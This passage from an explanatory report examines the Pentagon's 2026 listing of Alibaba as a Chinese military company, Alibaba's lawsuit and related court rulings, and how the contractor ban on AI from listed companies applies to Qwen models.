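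The Pentagon released the final list on 8 June, and the Federal Register published it two days later. It added 65 entities, of which 17 were parent companies, including Alibaba, and 48 were subsidiaries of companies already listed. The search company Baidu and the carmaker BYD were also added (O'Keeffe, 2026, *Pentagon accuses Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, three of China's biggest companies*). The full list now had 188 entities (Tang, 2026, *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department*). Two weeks later, Beijing imposed sanctions on ten American companies with military business.

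The Chinese developers that competed most closely with Qwen in open models, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and MiniMax, are not on the list. It does include Tencent, Huawei and SenseTime, which also develop AI models.

### The published reasons

The Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) gives its case against Alibaba in two sentences. It states that Alibaba is "indirectly affiliated with SASAC" and is a military-civil fusion contributor because it is affiliated with MIIT. It does not identify the intermediary behind the indirect link or describe Alibaba's relationship with MIIT. Kobes and colleagues write that the department based the second finding on "projects with" MIIT, but the notice mentions no projects.

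The department gave the same two reasons for listing Baidu and SenseTime. In the notice, it claims that Tencent is indirectly affiliated with the PLA and that the router maker TP-Link is directly affiliated with it, but it does not claim that Alibaba has any link to the PLA. It also doesn't mention Qwen, the distillation accusations or CAISI's tests of Chinese models.

These reasons do little to distinguish Alibaba from other large Chinese technology companies. MIIT regulates the whole industry, and a company of Alibaba's size will have dealings with many state-owned businesses. The department has not published the details that would show whether such dealings amount to a "close" association, but it may have them. For WuXi AppTec, a Chinese company that does research and manufacturing for drug makers, the department published one sentence but had a supporting internal report of more than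 20 pages.

In an earlier White House memo, American officials made the much more serious allegation that Alibaba gave technical support to Chinese military operations against targets in the United States. The Financial Times, which reported on the memo in November 2025, could not verify the claim, and Alibaba called it false. The claim does not appear in the June notice. Officials may have considered the evidence too sensitive to publish or too weak to use, or they may not have needed it, because affiliation with SASAC is enough for a listing.

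Supporters see the list as a warning about companies that could serve China's military, whatever they sell today. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, called the June additions "a warning to American businesses, all levels of government, and the American people". *Updated Pentagon List Targets China's Military-Civil Fusion Program* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, described the list as a warning shot at Beijing and Wall Street. On this view, the broad definition is deliberate, because military-civil fusion is meant to make private technology available to the armed forces. But this argument applies to Chinese technology companies in general and is not evidence of anything Alibaba has done.

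### Alibaba's reply and lawsuit

Alibaba denies the Pentagon's allegations. A spokesperson said the company is neither a Chinese military company nor part of any military-civil fusion strategy, according to *Alibaba sues US defense department over 1260H tag* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Alibaba says it builds its products for retail, logistics and business technology, not for defence or intelligence.

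Alibaba sued over the June listing on 23 June in the federal court in San Jose, California. In its complaint, Alibaba says that the designation has "no basis in fact or law" and that the Pentagon did not follow a fair process. According to 凤凰网科技, Alibaba also says that it discussed the matter with American officials and submitted written material, to which the Pentagon never replied.

Alibaba told the court that it was losing supporters in the United States and that this was significant damage because its business depends on the trust of American partners. In a separate statement, it called itself the main gateway to the Chinese market for many American businesses and said the label "casts a shadow over every US relationship the company maintains".

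Alibaba has won two early rulings, but both concern lobbyists, not its place on the list. A separate law bars the Pentagon from contracting with a company if it, its parent or its subsidiary uses a lobbying firm that also works for a listed company. When the rule took effect at the end of June, Washington's lobbyists had to choose between Chinese clients and defence contractors. All of Alibaba's lobbyists dropped it, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba gets reprieve on lobbying ban tied to US blacklist* (2026), but Reuters' source said Alibaba fired dozens of lobbyists.

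In early July the judge gave Alibaba temporary relief while she considered whether the lobbying rule was constitutional. On 26 October she granted a preliminary injunction. While the case continues, it stops the government from denying Pentagon contracts to companies because they share lobbyists with Alibaba (Baptista and Chen, 2026, *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*). Bloomberg's *Alibaba Wins Ruling on Lobbying Ban Tied to US Blacklist* (2026) called the decision a win in Alibaba's challenge to the blacklist, but the judge has not ruled on the listing itself.

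The injunction restores a way for Alibaba to argue its case to Congress and the administration. It applies only to Alibaba, and two BYD subsidiaries have sued separately, arguing that the lobbying rule violates their right to free speech.

### How courts treated earlier challengers

The Pentagon had a good record in court when it listed Alibaba. WilmerHale wrote in June that the department had so far succeeded in defending its use of Section 1260H. But in August the department suffered setbacks in three cases within 11 days.

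WuXi AppTec won its case on the facts. On 7 August, Chief Judge James Boasberg of the federal district court in Washington found all three of the Pentagon's reasons for listing the company factually deficient, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). The Pentagon had claimed that a fund linked to a state-owned aviation company held 5.32 per cent of WuXi. *药明康德挑战1260H认定获得“阶段性胜利”，美国当地法院批准初步禁令申请* (陈, 2026) reported that this figure was actually the share of the fund's own assets invested in WuXi. WuXi put the fund's stake at about 0.001 per cent.

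The other two reasons relied on Chinese government tables of approved medical research, which the department read as evidence that WuXi had done joint studies with universities under China's defence science agency and with a PLA hospital. But the tables listed WuXi or its subsidiaries only as outside laboratories. The applicant in the hospital study was the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk.

Boasberg blocked WuXi AppTec's listing while the case continued. The Pentagon removed the company in November, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says Pentagon Removed WuXi AppTec After Court Injunction* (2026), but kept the right to list it again (Zhang, *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order*, 2026).

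DJI's appeal shows that the Pentagon can need little evidence to list a company. The department relied on a news article reporting that a Chinese planning agency had recognised DJI as one of 1,636 "National Enterprise Technology Centers", a status that brings tax breaks and subsidies. DJI said it had never received any assistance through that status. The appeals court in Washington held on 14 August that the department could reasonably infer from the article that DJI did benefit. It also rejected DJI's complaint that Volkswagen, Nissan and Nokia Bell had the same status but were not on the list.

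But DJI won on another point. The department had also found that DJI contributed to China's defence industry, but had blacked out its entire explanation. DroneLife, a drone news site, quoted the court's conclusion that there was "no publicly stated rationale" for this finding. The judges sent the case back to the lower court, which may now examine the classified record, but DJI remains on the list.

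Four days later the same court ruled for Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, on the process. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026), it held that the Constitution requires the Pentagon to take these steps before it lists a company:

1. Tell the company that it intends to list it.
2. Disclose the unclassified evidence on which it plans to rely.
3. Give the company a meaningful chance to respond, at least in writing.

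The right arises because a listing both harms a company's reputation and disqualifies it from government contracts. DJI had argued instead that the label largely shut it out of its trade, and lost because it still led the world drone market. In Hesai's case, the government argued that advance warning would let companies hide their ties to Beijing. The judges said it had not shown how warning Hesai, a publicly traded company already on the list, would allow this. They did not decide whether the evidence against Hesai was good enough.

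The Hesai ruling helps Alibaba if the Pentagon withheld its evidence before June. Alibaba's written submission would not fix that, because a company cannot properly answer evidence it has not seen. WuXi had also met officials and answered their questions, but it saw excerpts of the department's report only after it sued.

The DJI ruling casts doubt on the claim that Alibaba is a military-civil fusion contributor. In the June notice, the Pentagon supports that claim only by citing Alibaba's affiliation with MIIT, and does not say what the company contributes to China's defence industry. But Alibaba must also defeat the SASAC claim, which could by itself keep the company on the list. The WuXi ruling shows that a judge may check such a claim against the original documents.

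Alibaba could still lose. Decisions by the courts in Washington do not bind a judge in California, though she may find them persuasive. Even if Alibaba wins on procedural grounds, the Pentagon could show the company its evidence, consider the reply and list it again.

### What follows from the listing

The listing imposes no formal sanctions. It does not freeze Alibaba's assets, close its American business or prohibit Americans from dealing with it. Section 1260H originally had no consequences beyond publicity, but Congress has since used other laws to attach restrictions to it.

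Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon has not been allowed to enter into, renew or extend contracts with listed companies or companies they control. From 30 June 2027 the ban will also cover other suppliers' goods and services that include anything a listed company produced or developed. Listed companies also cannot contract with the Department of Homeland Security or receive certain grants and loans from the Department of Energy.

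Alibaba sells little to the American military, so its direct loss from the listing is probably small. It may lose more from customers and partners who stop doing business with it before any law requires them to. Boasberg found that WuXi's customers and suppliers cancelled contracts and moved business to competitors within weeks of its listing. But WuXi earned about 70 per cent of its revenue from American customers, so Alibaba's losses may be much smaller.

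Companies that supply Alibaba must now take more care under American export rules. These rules restrict sales of many goods, software and technologies to "military end users" in China. The Pentagon defines a military company differently, so the listing does not make Alibaba a military end user. Kobes and colleagues call the listing a red flag that obliges a supplier to investigate before sending Alibaba anything the rules cover. That investigation could delay purchases of the equipment Alibaba uses to train and run Qwen, even where the sale is legal.

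Americans could eventually be barred from trading Alibaba's shares. The Treasury Department keeps a separate list of Chinese companies whose publicly traded securities Americans may not buy or sell. Morrison Foerster (2026), a law firm, warns that companies on the Pentagon's list may be at greater risk of being added to the Treasury's. A law passed in December 2025 requires the president to report to Congress within two years on whether any companies on the Pentagon's list qualify for the Treasury's. If the Treasury added Alibaba, Americans who already held its shares could keep them but would need the government's permission to sell.

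### A contractor that runs Qwen on its own machines

Section 1532 of the 2026 defence authorisation act also prohibits contractors from using AI developed by a listed company while they carry out a Pentagon contract. The ban took effect on 17 January 2026 and has applied to Alibaba since June.

Suppose that a company writes maintenance manuals for the Air Force and uses Qwen3.5 to draft them. It could run the downloaded weights on its own servers, or it could pay for the model through Alibaba's service. The main rules would apply as follows:

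| Rule | Downloaded weights | Alibaba's service |
|---|---|---|
| No AI from listed companies in Pentagon work | Applies | Applies |
| No Pentagon contracts with listed companies | Does not apply, because Alibaba is not a party | Could apply if Alibaba acts as a subcontractor |
| From June 2027, no products that include a listed company's goods or services | Unclear | Unclear, but a greater risk |
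| Export controls on technical data | The contractor sends Alibaba nothing | Could apply to data in the prompts |

As Kobes and colleagues describe it, the AI ban depends on who developed the model, so it applies to Alibaba's Qwen3.5 whether a contractor downloads it, rents it from Alibaba or rents it from an American host such as Fireworks AI. Running the model locally protects the contractor's data but doesn't exempt the contractor from the ban. Nor does the Apache licence, which gives Alibaba's permission to use the model but cannot override a federal ban.

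The contractor could ask the Secretary for a waiver, but it would have to show that it has no reasonable alternative and has adequately reduced the risks. The lack of an alternative would be hard to show for drafting manuals, since American companies sell stronger models and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is free to download. A contractor with a more specialised need, such as one that had spent months adapting Qwen to its own data, might have a better argument, but it would still have to explain why it could not adapt another model.

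The ban covers work on Pentagon contracts, so a contractor could apparently still use Qwen for its civilian customers if it kept the two kinds of work apart. Kobes and colleagues advise contractors to make sure Alibaba's AI has no access to Pentagon systems or devices. A shared coding assistant running on Qwen could break the rule if an engineer used it on a military project, even for an hour.

The two arrangements differ more under the other rules. A contractor that pays Alibaba is doing business with a listed company. Kobes and colleagues read the contract ban as covering subcontracts as well as direct contracts, though a general subscription might not count as a subcontract. The contractor would also be sending its prompts to Alibaba, which could count as a transfer under the export rules if the prompts contained controlled technical data. Neither problem arises with downloaded weights.

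Lawyers are less sure about the product ban that starts in June 2027. WilmerHale reads the law as allowing the Pentagon to buy finished goods and components that contain parts from listed companies. Kobes and colleagues expect the ban to reach into supply chains, but say it remains to be seen how far the regulations will go. Both discuss physical products more than software, so it is unclear whether model weights inside a larger program would count as a permitted component.

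It is also unclear whether a manual "includes" Alibaba's product if Qwen drafted some of the text. The natural reading is that it does not, since the document contains no part of the model. That reasoning does not apply to software delivered with the weights inside it. A supplier that guesses wrong could face a claim under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that deceive the government about what they sell it.

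The ban is hardest to apply to models that others have built from Qwen. If an American company trains Qwen3.5 further and sells the result under its own name, either company could reasonably count as the developer. A strict reading would cover any model that contains Alibaba's weights, and developers have published more than 150,000 Qwen derivatives. A looser reading would let a contractor avoid the ban by making a trivial change. Neither law firm's guide addresses this question, so a cautious contractor will want to know which model its supplier started from.

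The listing changes little for an American company with no government business. Airbnb can keep using Qwen for customer service, and a hospital can run the model on its own servers. If Alibaba wins its case and comes off the list, the restrictions tied to the listing will no longer apply to Qwen.

### Bans aimed at Chinese models

Section 1532 is the broadest federal restriction on the use of Qwen, but it applies to Alibaba's models only because the company is on the list. In June 2025, members of both parties in Congress introduced a bill that targeted Chinese AI more directly, the No Adversarial AI Act. It would bar federal agencies from using AI developed in China and other rival countries, with exceptions for purposes such as research. The ban would extend beyond the Pentagon and would not depend on evidence about a particular company.

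Several states acted earlier, in response to DeepSeek-R1. Texas banned DeepSeek from government devices in January 2025, and New York and Virginia followed in February. In January 2026, five months before the Pentagon's final listing, Texas added Alibaba to its list of prohibited technologies. These bans apply only to state governments' devices and networks, so private companies can still use the models.

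Restrictions are easier to apply to an app than to a model. An administrator can block DeepSeek's app or Alibaba's website on an official's phone. It is much harder to tell whether an American supplier's service runs on Qwen, since the supplier may host the weights on its own servers under another name.
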